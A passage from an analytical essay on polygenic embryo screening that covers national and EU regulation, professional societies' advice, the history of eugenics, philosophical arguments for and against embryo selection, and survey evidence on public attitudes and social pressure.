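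The evidence about UK Biobank is weaker. In 2024 the Guardian reported on recordings in which members of a group that promotes such racial claims said they had obtained the biobank's data. UK Biobank said it had found no evidence of this. Participants have little control in either situation, much like the volunteers who filled in the Eugenics Record Office's family forms.

### Germany, France, Israel and China

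*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) reviews the rules in ten countries with many IVF patients. The table gives its results for Germany, France and China. The review does not cover Israel, so the Israel row describes that country's general rules.

| Country | Legal basis | Main limits on embryo tests | Who oversees them | Polygenic ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Embryo Protection Act, amended in 2011 | Serious genetic illness, or abnormalities that lead to stillbirth or miscarriage | An interdisciplinary ethics commission | Probably not permitted |
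| France | Bioethics laws of 2004, 2011 and 2021 | Severe and incurable disease, or a tissue match for a sick sibling | Prenatal diagnosis centres; the Biomedicine Agency for tissue matching | Probably not permitted |
| Israel | Health ministry rules | Choosing sex for non-medical reasons needs special permission | Clinics; a ministry committee for sex selection | Unclear |
| China | Health ministry rules of 2001 and 2003 | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked disease, and congenital anomalies | The clinic | Probably not permitted |

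"Probably" is Ishii's own reading of rules that mostly do not mention polygenic scores. Britain is the only one of the ten countries where he found an explicit official position that selecting embryos by these scores is unlawful. He classes polygenic selection as allowed in the United States and perhaps permitted for disease in Russia.

Such rules can change. Germany and Italy once banned all preimplantation genetic testing, then allowed it for serious disease after court rulings or public debate. Ishii thinks some countries may eventually accept polygenic scores for serious late-onset diseases that have no good treatment.

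### What EU product law requires

European Union law lets member states decide which embryos parents may select, but two EU regulations set standards for the products companies sell, including software.

The first is the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017. It covers software that a manufacturer intends for examining samples from the human body, including to provide information about a predisposition to disease. An embryo score for diabetes or breast cancer fits that description. The regulation sorts tests into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Class C includes human genetic testing and, separately, screening for congenital disorders in an embryo or foetus, so a disease score would most likely belong there.

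A class C product needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The manufacturer has to show that what the test measures is associated with the disease, that the test measures it accurately, and that the results correspond to patients' actual conditions. American laboratory inspections do not require the last of these. The EU rules have applied to new products since 26 May 2022. Some products already on sale have until the end of 2028 to comply, if they meet certain conditions.

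The regulation also applies to products used to provide a diagnostic service over the internet to people in the EU, so a company based in the United States may still be subject to it. Hospitals have an exemption for tests they make and use themselves, but it does not cover companies that sell scores to clinics or patients.

A score for IQ or height may fall outside the regulation because it has no medical purpose. In Brain Products (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held under an earlier law that equipment for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. If courts took the same view of embryo scores, the regulation would cover predictions of disease but not predictions of intelligence, which need independent checks at least as much.

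The second regulation is the AI Act of 2024. An AI system is high-risk under the act if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, including the diagnostics regulation, and those laws require an outside assessment. A class C disease score would therefore be high-risk if it counted as an AI system. The act defines AI systems broadly, as systems that infer from data how to produce outputs such as predictions. A model that uses neural networks would probably meet this definition. It is less clear whether a weighted sum with weights from regression would, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods.

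For high-risk systems, the act requires suitable training data, checks for bias, technical documentation and human oversight. The data rules would matter for families of non-European ancestry, whose scores are often less accurate. The 2024 text applies these duties to medical products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and in December it proposed removing most medical devices from the act's direct high-risk requirements.

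An IQ score that fell outside the diagnostics regulation would not be high-risk by this route. The act also lists specific high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but embryo selection is not on the list. Neither regulation applies in Great Britain.

### Does licensing put the state back in charge?

Some defenders of reproductive freedom object that licensing again lets the state decide which lives people may select against. People who live with a condition on the HFEA's public list can see that an official committee has approved testing to avoid it. The ban on preferring affected embryos goes further, since it overrides the parents' judgement.

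Supporters of licensing can reply that the HFEA has much less power than the eugenics boards had. It cannot order anyone to take a test or forbid anyone to have children, and the approval process starts with a family that wants to avoid a disease. Its decisions are also more open to challenge. Eight of the 13 members at the September 2025 board meeting were lay people, whereas doctors held two of the three seats on Germany's hereditary health courts.

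These differences rebut most of the comparison with the boards, but they don't justify every restriction. A couple with a diabetic child may reasonably ask why they can't use a score to lower the next child's risk. Abolishing the list would let them, but it would also leave companies to decide which traits to offer and how to weigh them, as Genomic Prediction did for its health index, without having to consult the public or explain their choices.

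## Professional societies: from eugenics to advice against embryo scoring

The United States has no regulator like Britain's HFEA to decide which embryo tests a clinic may use. The country's clearest advice against polygenic screening comes from professional societies of doctors and geneticists, which can criticise a practice but usually can't stop it. American neurologists were in the same position in 1936, when they published a report against compulsory sterilisation.

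### The neurologists' report of 1936

The report was a book, *Eugenical Sterilization*, by a committee of the American Neurological Association under Abraham Myerson of Boston. The association had approved the committee's conclusions at its annual meeting the year before.

Supporters of sterilisation relied on two statistical claims, and the committee checked both. The first was that mental disease was increasing. Stix (1937) explained in a review of the book *Eugenical Sterilization* that the committee traced the rise in some states to an ageing population, city families with less room to care for sick relatives, and new hospital places. The rate of each disease at a given age had hardly changed in twenty years.

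The second claim was that mentally ill and feeble-minded people had more children than everyone else. The little research available suggested that few mentally ill people married and that those who did had few children. Even Paul Popenoe, a leading campaigner for sterilisation, had written that California's institutional patients would not have enough children to replace themselves.

The committee thought there might be an inherited factor in schizophrenia, manic depression and epilepsy, but found far fewer cases within families than Mendel's laws predicted. Ernst Rüdin had found the same for schizophrenia twenty years earlier. Feeble-mindedness looked more hereditary to the committee, although environment might also play an important part.

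TIME's *Sterilization Flayed* printed the committee's recommendations. The committee opposed sterilising healthy people to prevent illness in their descendants, which Harry Laughlin's model law would have allowed. It saw "no sound scientific basis" for sterilising anyone for immorality or bad character, the kind of evidence Virginia had used against Carrie Buck. It recommended that sterilisation under any law be voluntary, and that the law cover people both inside and outside institutions.

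Sterilisation still continued, partly because the committee had not rejected it outright. The committee accepted voluntary operations in selected cases of Huntington's disease, familial feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic depression and epilepsy, all of which were also on the German list. It wanted specialist boards to run the system and legal protection for board members and surgeons. Alberta already had a board made up mostly of professionals, and in 1937 the province abolished the consent requirement for anyone classed as mentally defective.

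Some of the committee's arguments were also weak. It listed Beethoven, Newton and Tolstoy among the "more or less mad" children of similar parents, a judgement about the dead much like those in the Eugenics Record Office's pedigrees. It defended feeble-minded people mainly as useful workers in a world with "much low-grade work to be done". The committee was arguing against sterilising them, but it accepted the eugenicists' ranking of people by usefulness.

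The association had no power over state legislatures, and Buck v. Bell still allowed compulsory sterilisation laws. According to *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015), supporters of sterilisation also changed their reasons from the late 1930s, presenting it as a way to protect vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy. The committee's findings on heredity did not rebut that argument, and North Carolina's officials continued to use it for decades.

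### Apologies from geneticists and psychologists

The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) was founded in 1948, shortly before sterilisation in North Carolina peaked. The society did not directly support the eugenics movement, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism* reports that nine of its early leaders also held leading posts in the American Eugenics Society, three of them while president of ASHG. Nash Herndon, a medical geneticist in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, who supported eugenic sterilisation, headed both societies in the 1950s. Franz Kallmann, who had trained in Rüdin's department in Munich, helped to found ASHG.

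These figures come from a review that ASHG began after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020. It hired an outside contractor and appointed a panel of 13 experts, listed in *Facing Our History* (2023). When the society published the results in January 2023, it apologised for its early leaders' part in the eugenics movement and for its own failure to respond to other harms done in the name of genetics.

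Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, list some of those other episodes, including screening for sickle cell disease, false information about men with an extra Y chromosome (whom some researchers had described as prone to violence), and racial stereotypes about intelligence. Robert Resta is a retired genetic counsellor, and Diane Paul is a historian who co-wrote the study of why Heron and Pearson's criticism had so little effect. They find much to admire in the society's willingness to acknowledge this history, though their title suggests they think it has only partly succeeded.

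ASHG's silence mattered because its members had the expertise that the state boards claimed to have. If ASHG had stated in the 1950s that a low IQ score could not show what a woman's children would be like, it might have helped people who wanted to appeal. The society did not publish a statement against using genetic information to restrict reproductive freedom until 1999, 25 years after North Carolina's last operations.

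The American Psychological Association apologised in October 2021 for promoting racism and failing to challenge it. The history it published alongside the apology covers psychologists' work in eugenics and intelligence testing. Robert Yerkes was the association's president when he led the testing of army recruits in the First World War.

### What the societies now advise

Several professional societies have advised against polygenic embryo screening since 2021. The European Society of Human Genetics (ESHG) was the first, and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) endorsed its position. In the United States, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued a statement written by Grebe and colleagues, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) published its opinion in December 2025. According to Grebe and colleagues, the American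 Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) also rejects the clinical use of polygenic embryo scores.

| Society | Year | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ESHG | 2021 | Clinical use is "unproven" and "unethical"; public debate should come before any further use |
| ESHRE | After 2021 | The scores "cannot be supported in clinical practice" |
| ACMG | 2024 | "It should not be offered as a clinical service" |
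| ASRM | 2025 | Do not offer it clinically; use it only in research that an ethics board supervises |

ESHRE gives four reasons against embryo scoring. A couple has few embryos, and each will have a raised score for something, so rejecting those with very high scores cannot reduce risk by much. Embryos from the same parents share many small risk factors. The scores leave out environment and medical history. Researchers poorly understand how genetic variants interact, so selecting against one disease might raise the risk of another.

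The first reason is right about rejecting high scores, but the companies now mostly rank embryos, and calculations by Lencz and colleagues show that picking the lowest score works much better. The second is true, but those calculations already allow for it. The third makes any single forecast less certain but has little effect on the ranking, because one couple's embryos would grow up in much the same home. The fourth is a reason for caution, although studies so far have found only modest side effects. These points support ESHRE's view that individual predictions are unreliable, but not its description of clinical utility as "low to non-existent" for every couple.

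In the more detailed ACMG statement, Grebe and colleagues say the best evidence would be a trial showing that children chosen by score are healthier than they would otherwise have been. For most of the diseases, this would take decades. Type 1 diabetes starts early enough for a trial of about ten years, but it is becoming more common worldwide, presumably because the environment is changing. Even if the trial succeeded, a score calculated ten years from now might not predict the disease in the following decade.

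Without a trial, they regard sibling comparisons as the strongest evidence available. These comparisons too may mislead if parents treat a child differently because they selected it. Parents also care about how much illness a child will have over a lifetime, while the companies' figures mostly show whether the child will ever get a diagnosis.

ASRM shares most of these doubts and adds concerns about families. If parents transfer their lowest-risk embryo first, they may come to see the children born later as less healthy. Parents might push a child towards or away from certain activities because of a score, and a child who believes their genetic risk is low might take less care. These worries are plausible, but ASRM offers no evidence of how often they would occur.

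ASRM also argues that people should be free to choose, but that "autonomy alone is not a sufficient justification" for offering an unsettled technology widely.

### The traits ASRM will not discuss

ASRM's opinion covers use of the test for disease. ASRM says that nobody should use the test to select for traits such as height, intelligence or eye colour, calls trait selection outside "the scope of reproductive medicine", and declines to discuss it further.

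A doctor whose patient asks about an IQ score therefore gets a clear answer from ASRM but no reasons to give the patient. The opinion does not cover how many IQ points selection might add, how well the scores predict differences between siblings, or what a child might lose. Patients can get answers to the first two questions from the companies, which have a financial interest in selling the scores.

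ASRM has given advice on choosing embryos for non-medical reasons before, though it may not want to make trait selection look respectable by debating it. In a 2018 opinion on tests that happen to reveal an embryo's sex, it said clinics may adopt a policy against choosing by sex. The argument about scope also doesn't change what clinics do, because an IQ score needs the same IVF cycle, biopsy and transfer as a diabetes score, and fertility doctors carry out all three.

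### What happens to a clinic that ignores the advice

The ACMG statement opens with a disclaimer that following it is "completely voluntary", and ASRM says its opinion is not meant to be "the only approved standard of practice". A clinic that offered polygenic screening against their advice might still face consequences in four ways.

**Membership.** A society can expel a member, but expulsion does not take away a doctor's licence. In 2008 Michael Kamrava, a fertility doctor in Beverly Hills, transferred twelve embryos to Nadya Suleman, who gave birth to octuplets. ASRM's guidelines recommended no more than two for a woman of her age. ASRM expelled Kamrava in 2009, but he kept his licence until California's medical board revoked it in 2011. The harm in that case was obvious within months, whereas a misleading risk score would give a medical board much less to act on. Clinics that belong to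 SART also risk losing their membership, but they could stay open without it except in Tennessee, where membership is compulsory.

Accreditation inspections of IVF laboratories mainly cover staff, equipment, records and embryo handling. A laboratory can do well in all these areas and still send its biopsies to a company whose scores ASRM advises against using.

Health insurers often discourage unproven tests by refusing to pay for them, but they can't discourage polygenic screening this way because patients already pay for it themselves. Malpractice insurers could exclude the test or charge doctors more to cover it, but they have little reason to hurry if claims may take decades to arrive.

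**Malpractice.** American courts generally ask whether a doctor gave the care that a competent specialist would have given. A society's advice is evidence of that standard but not conclusive, and the disclaimers help a clinic that did not follow the advice. The ACMG encourages clinicians to record why they used a test, whether or not they followed its statement. A patient might have a stronger case by arguing that the doctor never mentioned the societies' advice. Grebe and colleagues warn that people may assume the medical community has approved any test on sale, but tests can be sold in the United States without that approval. They say clinicians should explain this and may refuse to provide the test.

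### How far clinicians comply

American clinics do not have to report whether they use polygenic scores, so there is no official figure for how many follow the societies' advice. But clinics must have biopsied every embryo that the companies have scored. Some clinics may not order scores themselves, and may only hand over the data from a chromosome test and then transfer the embryo the patient asks for.

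The use of PGT-A, the chromosome test, suggests that such advice can achieve little. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists does not recommend PGT-A as a routine test for infertile women because its benefit is unproven, but Grebe and colleagues report that fertility doctors use it widely.

However, doctors do not seem eager to add polygenic scores. ASRM cites an interview study in which patients were interested but clinicians had reservations. Clinicians may set those reservations aside if patients keep asking and a nearby clinic agrees to provide the scores.

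Critics outside medicine want more than advice. Biopolitical Times' *ACMG*, a 2023 post on the blog of the Center for Genetics and Society, welcomed the ACMG's position but expressed hope that the college's next documents would examine the companies' commercial interests and recommend "enforceable legal restrictions". The ACMG's 2024 statement left social, ethical and regulatory questions aside. ASRM does call for a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for polygenic screening, but it is warier of state governments. The page with its press release on the opinion (ASRM, 2025) also lists an announcement warning that state bills on IVF reporting would replace medical expertise with political oversight.

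### Who pays the advisers

ASRM required its committee members to disclose financial ties to companies that sell goods or services for treating patients. Members with a conflict took no part in the opinion. The ACMG statement has ten authors. One directed a molecular testing laboratory, and the others declared no conflicts, although one of them worked for a chain of fertility clinics while the group was preparing the statement.

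These ties seem unlikely to have biased the societies against screening. Fertility doctors would earn more if healthy couples went through IVF to have their embryos scored. The societies are advising their own members to turn down that income, which makes the advice more credible.

Patient counselling involves a more serious conflict of interest. According to Grebe and colleagues, most IVF clinics do not employ a certified genetic counsellor and rely on remote services or on counsellors who work for the testing laboratory. The person who explains a score's limits may therefore work for the company that sells it. Grebe and colleagues recommend independent counsellors or, failing that, openness about the arrangement.

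### Are the societies too cautious?

Not all scientists agree with the societies. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the companies' promises have exposed a divide among scientists. Supporters of screening include researchers at the companies and some bioethicists.

Their best argument is that no score for a disease of old age could meet the societies' standard of proof. Grebe and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest testing the method in stages, but add that the difficulty of proving a benefit may be reason enough to reject the procedure. They don't say what evidence short of a trial would be sufficient.

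Supporters also point out that a couple with several embryos has to choose one anyway. If they have already had IVF and a biopsy for another reason, a score adds little physical risk, and even a small gain might be worthwhile. Grebe and colleagues agree that benefit could exceed harm for such couples once someone has proved the scores useful. For a fertile couple who would go through IVF only to get a score, they think the harm may be greater. A single recommendation for everybody hides this difference, as well as the difference between couples with and without a family history of a disease.

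ASRM has changed its advice before. It called egg freezing experimental until 2012, then dropped the label after trials showed that frozen eggs worked about as well as fresh ones. But researchers in those trials only had to wait for a pregnancy to see the result.

ASRM's recommendation would still let patients have their embryos scored within a research study. A study could enrol couples who are already having IVF and have a strong family history of a disease, give them independent counselling, and follow the children. The companies have little reason to take part while they can sell the same scores outside a study.

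## Whether parents' selection of embryos is eugenics

The professional societies object mainly that nobody has shown polygenic scores to be useful, and better evidence could answer that. Critics who call embryo selection eugenics would often object even to an accurate score. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The eugenics movement did something wrong, apart from its mistakes about heredity.
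2. Part of what it did wrong was X.
3. Parents who select embryos by genetic score also do X, or help to bring it about.
4. Selecting embryos is therefore wrong for the same reason.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but people disagree about what X is. If X is coercion, the third premise is false, because nobody forces parents to buy a score. If X also includes ranking people by heredity, claiming false certainty or pressuring families, the third premise could be true.

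### What the word covers

If eugenics means a programme to improve a population's heredity, a couple who pick the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes are not practising it, because they are trying only to have a healthy child. But a government that paid for embryo scores to reduce the number of citizens with diabetes would be practising eugenics, even if every couple took part willingly.

Some writers use "eugenics" more broadly. *From Public Eugenics to Private Eugenics* applies it to parents' own choices, since parents may believe they are improving their offspring. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, uses it in the literal sense of "good genes". The historian Diane Paul has pointed out that some people define eugenics by its aims and others by its methods or effects, so they can agree on the facts about a practice and still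 disagree about what to call it. *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* treats the choice of label as a semantic question and the ethics of the practice as the important one.

### The defence: parents choose freely

In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of "procreative beneficence", under which couples should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. The principle covers traits such as intelligence as well as disease. Savulescu also thinks parents should be free to ignore it, and has defended the right of deaf couples to choose a deaf child, which British law denies them.

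Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, restate the principle as a "significant moral reason", which other reasons can outweigh. They define disability by its effect on a person's well-being in particular circumstances, so the same condition could be a disability in one society but not another. Parents have no reason to select against a trait merely because it is unusual.

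In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar kept the word "eugenics" but put parents in charge instead of the state. The old eugenicists wanted to impose one ideal of a good human being. In Agar's version, the state favors no ideal, and parents follow their own values as long as they do not restrict the child's ability to choose a different life. Agar compares this with upbringing, arguing that if parents may raise a child's abilities through schooling, it is hard to see why they may not do so through genes.

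In *Defending eugenics* (2018), the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly makes the stronger claim that parents have growing moral reasons to consider how their choices will affect their children and "how their children are likely to affect other people". The second consideration is closer to the old eugenics movement, which also judged children by their expected benefit or harm to society. The paper led to petitions and calls for Anomaly's dismissal, and the philosopher Robert Wilson published a reply titled "Eugenics Undefended".

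Anomaly now has a commercial interest in the question. Free Radicals' *Selecting the Superman?* describes him as a co-founder of Herasight, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Making babies in the lab?* (2025) describes him as its head of communications. The paper came out seven years before Herasight entered the market, so the company's sales are unlikely to explain it, but his more recent statements also promote a product. In The College Fix's *Academics develop tool to help IVF parents decide which embryos to destroy*, he said Herasight did not want to promote screening as something everyone should do or that states should require.

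### Was coercion the only wrong?

The history makes it hard to equate eugenics with coercion. Britain's Eugenics Society backed a bill for voluntary sterilisation, which failed in 1931, and American eugenicists ran "fitter family" contests at state fairs. Daniel Kevles's *In the Name of Eugenics* describes a movement that included lectures, exhibitions and marriage advice, as well as a reforming wing that rejected much of the racial doctrine but still hoped to improve human heredity. Nor was coercion the only wrong, since a field worker's chart that classed a poor family as defective for generations was regrettable even if no one was sterilised because of it.

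Some defenders of embryo selection concede that coercion was not the only thing wrong with eugenics. Munday and Savulescu, in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, name two evils of eugenic policy: it was forced on people, and it implied that the lives of people with poorer health or lower well-being have less value. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay that supports the technology, also calls it "shallow" to say that eugenics was bad simply because it was coercive.

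Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, argues that people object to the goal of past eugenics as well as its methods. He calls it "a morally reprehensible arrogance" to judge which human beings are best. If ranking people was part of what made past eugenics wrong, we need to ask whether parents who select embryos do it too.

Savulescu's side can answer that a life may go better or worse for the person living it without that person having more or less worth. A doctor who treats pain assumes that life is better without it and does not look down on the patient. The distinction is sound, but Charles Davenport and Harry Laughlin ignored it when they called whole families worthless. Parents who choose between embryos can respect it, though it is easier to forget when a company reduces each embryo to one number and advertises with the slogan "Have your best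 baby".

The wrongs of the eugenics era also included false certainty. The officials who sterilised Carrie Buck and Leilani Muir presented guesses about the children these women would have as established fact. Companies that exaggerate what a genetic score can predict commit a milder form of this fault, but they could correct it by describing the score honestly. The fault is therefore a reason to regulate companies' claims, not to oppose selection itself.

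The sociologist Troy Duster made the argument about pressure in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990). He thought eugenics would return through medical screening and treatment, not through sterilisation boards. Each decision would look voluntary and sensible, in a society increasingly ready to explain crime or school failure by genes. The argument is about what happens when many people make the same choice, so showing that one couple chose freely does not refute it. But it is a forecast, and it needs evidence that the pressure is growing.

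### Does a duty to choose lead back to the state?

Sparrow also argues that procreative beneficence undermines the liberal protections its defenders offer. He first considers what "should" means in this principle. If it means only that parents have one reason among many to want a child with good prospects, nobody disagrees. If it means that parents have a duty, then those who leave the choice to chance do wrong, and other people may tell them so.

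The duty could help justify coercing parents as well as criticizing them. A child with a disability may need care that the community pays for. If parents had a moral duty to avoid this and failed in it, the state would have some grounds for making them comply. Savulescu opposes coercion because he values reproductive freedom, but Sparrow argues that this freedom rests on a separate principle and that procreative beneficence does not support it.

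A duty to choose the child with the best prospects would also turn existing prejudice into a reason for selection. In a racist society, children with lighter skin may have easier lives. If scientists found a genetic basis for homosexuality, parents in a hostile society would have a duty to select against it. Savulescu answers that society should fight the discrimination and leave parents' choices alone. Sparrow replies that programmes to fight discrimination cost taxpayers money, and that if parents are to blame for their choices, it is not obvious why everybody else should pay for these programmes.

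Sparrow also objects that "best" allows only one answer, so all parents ought to have clones of the same perfect embryo. This objection is weaker, because the principle applies to a couple's choice among the children they could have, and in practice couples choose among a few sibling embryos. Different couples would still have very different children.

The argument as a whole is effective against a strong duty to select embryos. It has little force against Agar, who claims only that parents may select, or against the 2009 version of the principle, which lets other reasons outweigh the reason to select. It may also apply to a company that tells customers that responsible parents buy its test.

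### The disability critique

Adrienne Asch, a blind psychologist and bioethicist, asked what selection implies about people already alive. She distinguished a woman who does not want any child from one who wants a child but rejects this particular one because of a test result. The second woman judges everything the child might have become by a single known trait. Asch supported legal abortion and did not seek to ban testing, but she wanted prospective parents to hear more about how people live with a disability.

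Philosophers call a related argument the expressivist objection. *Prenatal Screening, Reproductive Choice, and Public Health* quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare's version, which is that testing "sends the message that it would have been better" if disabled people had not been born.

In *Designer Babies?*, Hannah Rahim gives the usual reply that preventing a condition does not insult people who have it. People don't generally see vaccination against a disease as a judgement on those who have it. The comparison is imperfect, because a vaccine keeps a particular child healthy, while selection results in a different child. Still, it shows that someone can want to avoid an illness without feeling contempt for people who are ill.

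Few people learn of a private decision in a clinic, so it also conveys little of a message. A company's price list or an official list of conditions is public, so the objection applies more to institutions than to parents.

Rahim also notes that many disabled people report a quality of life similar to other people's, though other people tend to guess that it is much lower. This is a problem for any principle based on the "best life". A score may predict a disease or a test result, but well-being depends on much else. Even in Herasight's own data, siblings with higher intelligence scores were no happier overall.

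### Would the objections also rule out tests for single-gene disease?

A couple who use PGT-M to avoid passing on Huntington's disease also compare possible lives by their heredity, and a person with Huntington's might feel the same insult. Defenders of polygenic screening therefore ask why critics accept PGT-M but condemn polygenic screening.

One answer is that PGT-M gives a much more certain result than a polygenic score. This is a good reason to distrust exaggerated scores, but it would weaken if the scores improved, and it doesn't address the objection about ranking.

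Critics can also judge embryo selection by the severity of the condition it is meant to avoid. Ball finds it hard to see a problem with helping people avoid a debilitating or lethal condition, but objects to selling unproven predictions and selecting for traits such as intelligence. Sparrow likewise distinguishes concern for health from the pursuit of better human beings. This distinction allows most existing practice, but it does not match the division between single-gene and polygenic tests. Schizophrenia is polygenic and can ruin a life, and a couple with a strong family history of it may have a better reason to test than a couple avoiding a mild single-gene condition.

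Other critics accept the consequence and object to both tests. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, condemns "consumer eugenics" and says that even perfectly accurate tests would not justify destroying embryos or freezing them indefinitely. It quotes the editor Ari Schulman, who says embryo screening prevents disease "by killing the patient". This position is consistent, but it depends on giving an embryo the moral standing of a child. Much of the case fails without that premise, though the report's warning that selection could make parents' love more conditional does not depend on it.

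### Opponents on the right and the left

Religious opposition to eugenics is older than embryo testing. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and the Catholic Church today rejects preimplantation diagnosis because it leads to the destruction of embryos. Muslim opinion is less settled. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates, found that about 55% disagreed with polygenic embryo screening and 20.5% agreed. One student said that people should not go "against Allah's will" to improve their future, while another welcomed the technology as long as it did not conflict with religion. The survey covered only students in one country, so its results cannot be generalised to all Muslims.

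The American right is divided. President Trump has promised wider access to IVF, but The Federalist's *4 in 5 Americans Are Concerned About Silicon Valley's Unregulated Embryo Screening* (2025) reports that most Trump voters would outlaw screening for sex, appearance, personality or intelligence, though they are more tolerant of screening for disease.

Critics on the left, such as the Center for Genetics and Society, worry more about markets and inequality. Ball quotes a similar argument from a September 2026 commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which is not a party statement. According to the commentary, polygenic testing turns parenthood into "an individualised commodity", and leaving it to the market is "not a neutral policy choice" because companies then shape the future of reproduction.

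These groups agree on little else. A conservative who wants to protect every embryo and a progressive who wants equal access to IVF could support the same limits on IQ scores but disagree over whether clinics should discard embryos at all. The old eugenics movement also had both socialist and conservative supporters, so a broad coalition is not evidence that either side is right.

### What the public approves of, and what people choose

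Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, surveyed about 1,430 American adults, with quotas for age, gender and race. Before answering, participants watched an explanation and had to pass a comprehension test. Some 72% approved of people using the screening and 11% disapproved. Approval depended heavily on the purpose:

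| Purpose of selecting an embryo | Approve |
|---|---|
| Physical disease | 77% |
| Psychiatric illness | 72% |
| Behavioural traits | 36% |
| Physical traits | 30% |

Yet about 55% of the same people were very or extremely concerned that screening would promote eugenics. Many evidently see a danger in the practice and would allow it anyway. Opinions on screening were also not very firm. In a separate experiment with 192 people, 71% approved when the list of possible concerns came at the end of the survey, but only 43% when it came at the start. Seeing the concerns first mostly made people less certain, and disapproval rose by only about three points. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* warns that high approval in such surveys may reflect first impressions of the idea.

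A 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* separated wanting information from acting on it. University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* summarises the results. Researchers led by Edmond Awad recruited 1,467 Americans, with quotas to match the national population. They asked 735 whether they would test embryos for four attributes. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose between the embryos in each pair. The last column of the table shows how much less often people picked an embryo with an above-average chance of the attribute than one with an average chance.

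| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Impaired vision | 55% | 19 points |

People avoided a raised chance of low IQ about four-fifths as strongly as a raised chance of heart disease, and far more strongly than a raised chance of impaired vision, which is a medical condition. A sample of 623 adults in China showed a similar pattern, with slightly larger gaps. Savulescu, the senior author, concludes that rules should be based on how a trait affects a child's life, with less weight on whether it counts as medical.

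The journal accepted the design before the researchers collected any data, which makes it unlikely that Savulescu's known views shaped the analysis. But the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented every attribute in the same clear format, even though scores for behaviour are much less accurate within families. The questions were also about avoiding low IQ, which people may find easier to accept than selecting for high IQ, the subject of earlier surveys.

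The results do not help defenders of embryo selection answer the charge of eugenics. The sterilisation laws mainly targeted low intelligence and antisocial behaviour, and people choosing freely turned away from the same traits. Their freedom removes the coercion, but it would not prevent the uniform pattern of choices that Duster feared.

### Pressure through price

Price already limits who can use the scores. Brigida D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of at least $15,000 for an IVF cycle, and that a Nucleus plan covering both IVF and scoring costs about $40,000. Scoring five embryos with Orchid would therefore cost $12,500. In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, people interested in screening were willing to pay a median of $1,000, assuming someone else paid for the IVF. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic embryo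 screening*, many American IVF patients' interest depended on the price or on their family history.

Even free screening might be used unequally, because demand also differs by education. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of Americans how likely they would be to use free screening to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. The average answer was 48% among people with a bachelor's degree and 40% among people without one.

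Meyer and colleagues suggest that the gains could build up over generations and reinforce inherited wealth. That is conjecture, and it requires families to keep selecting embryos and to marry one another. Herasight estimates that selecting the best of five embryos would add 5.5 IQ points. If a child with that gain later had children with someone from an unselected family, those children would on average inherit about half of it. Belief in the scores might have a larger effect. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) speculates that parents will expect more of selected children and that others will face stigma as genetically inferior. This could happen even if the scores predicted very little.

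A high price limits one kind of social pressure to select embryos, since few people would blame a couple for not buying something they cannot afford. As the price falls, more couples could be expected to do it.

### Pressure through expectation

Meyer and colleagues tested this in a survey of 6,823 people, each of whom answered questions about polygenic screening, gene editing or a course for the SAT, a college admissions test. The researchers told some participants that one in ten people in their position used the service, and others that nine in ten did. Those given the higher figure said they were five percentage points more likely to use polygenic screening. The effect was similar for gene editing and the SAT course, at four points each.

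This is good evidence that other people's choices influence intentions, because participants were randomly assigned the figure they heard. The effect was small, but it came from one sentence about strangers. Friends, doctors and years of advertising might have a larger effect. The experiment didn't show that anyone felt forced.

Companies appeal to competition between parents. John Fechtel points out in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) that Nucleus ran subway advertisements with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby" in a city where parents already compete for nursery places. The College Fix quotes Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, as saying "Sex is for fun, and embryo screening is for babies". Anomaly distanced Herasight from that view, but according to Free Radicals, he expects a "preference cascade" to make embryo selection normal and thinks this will be good for humanity.

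Attitudes to reproduction can change fast. Meyer and colleagues cite a 1969 poll in which most Americans objected to IVF, and a 1978 poll, taken a month after the first IVF birth, in which more than 60% supported it. But people can widely accept a practice without treating it as an obligation. Most people accept IVF today, and fertile couples are not generally criticized for conceiving without it.

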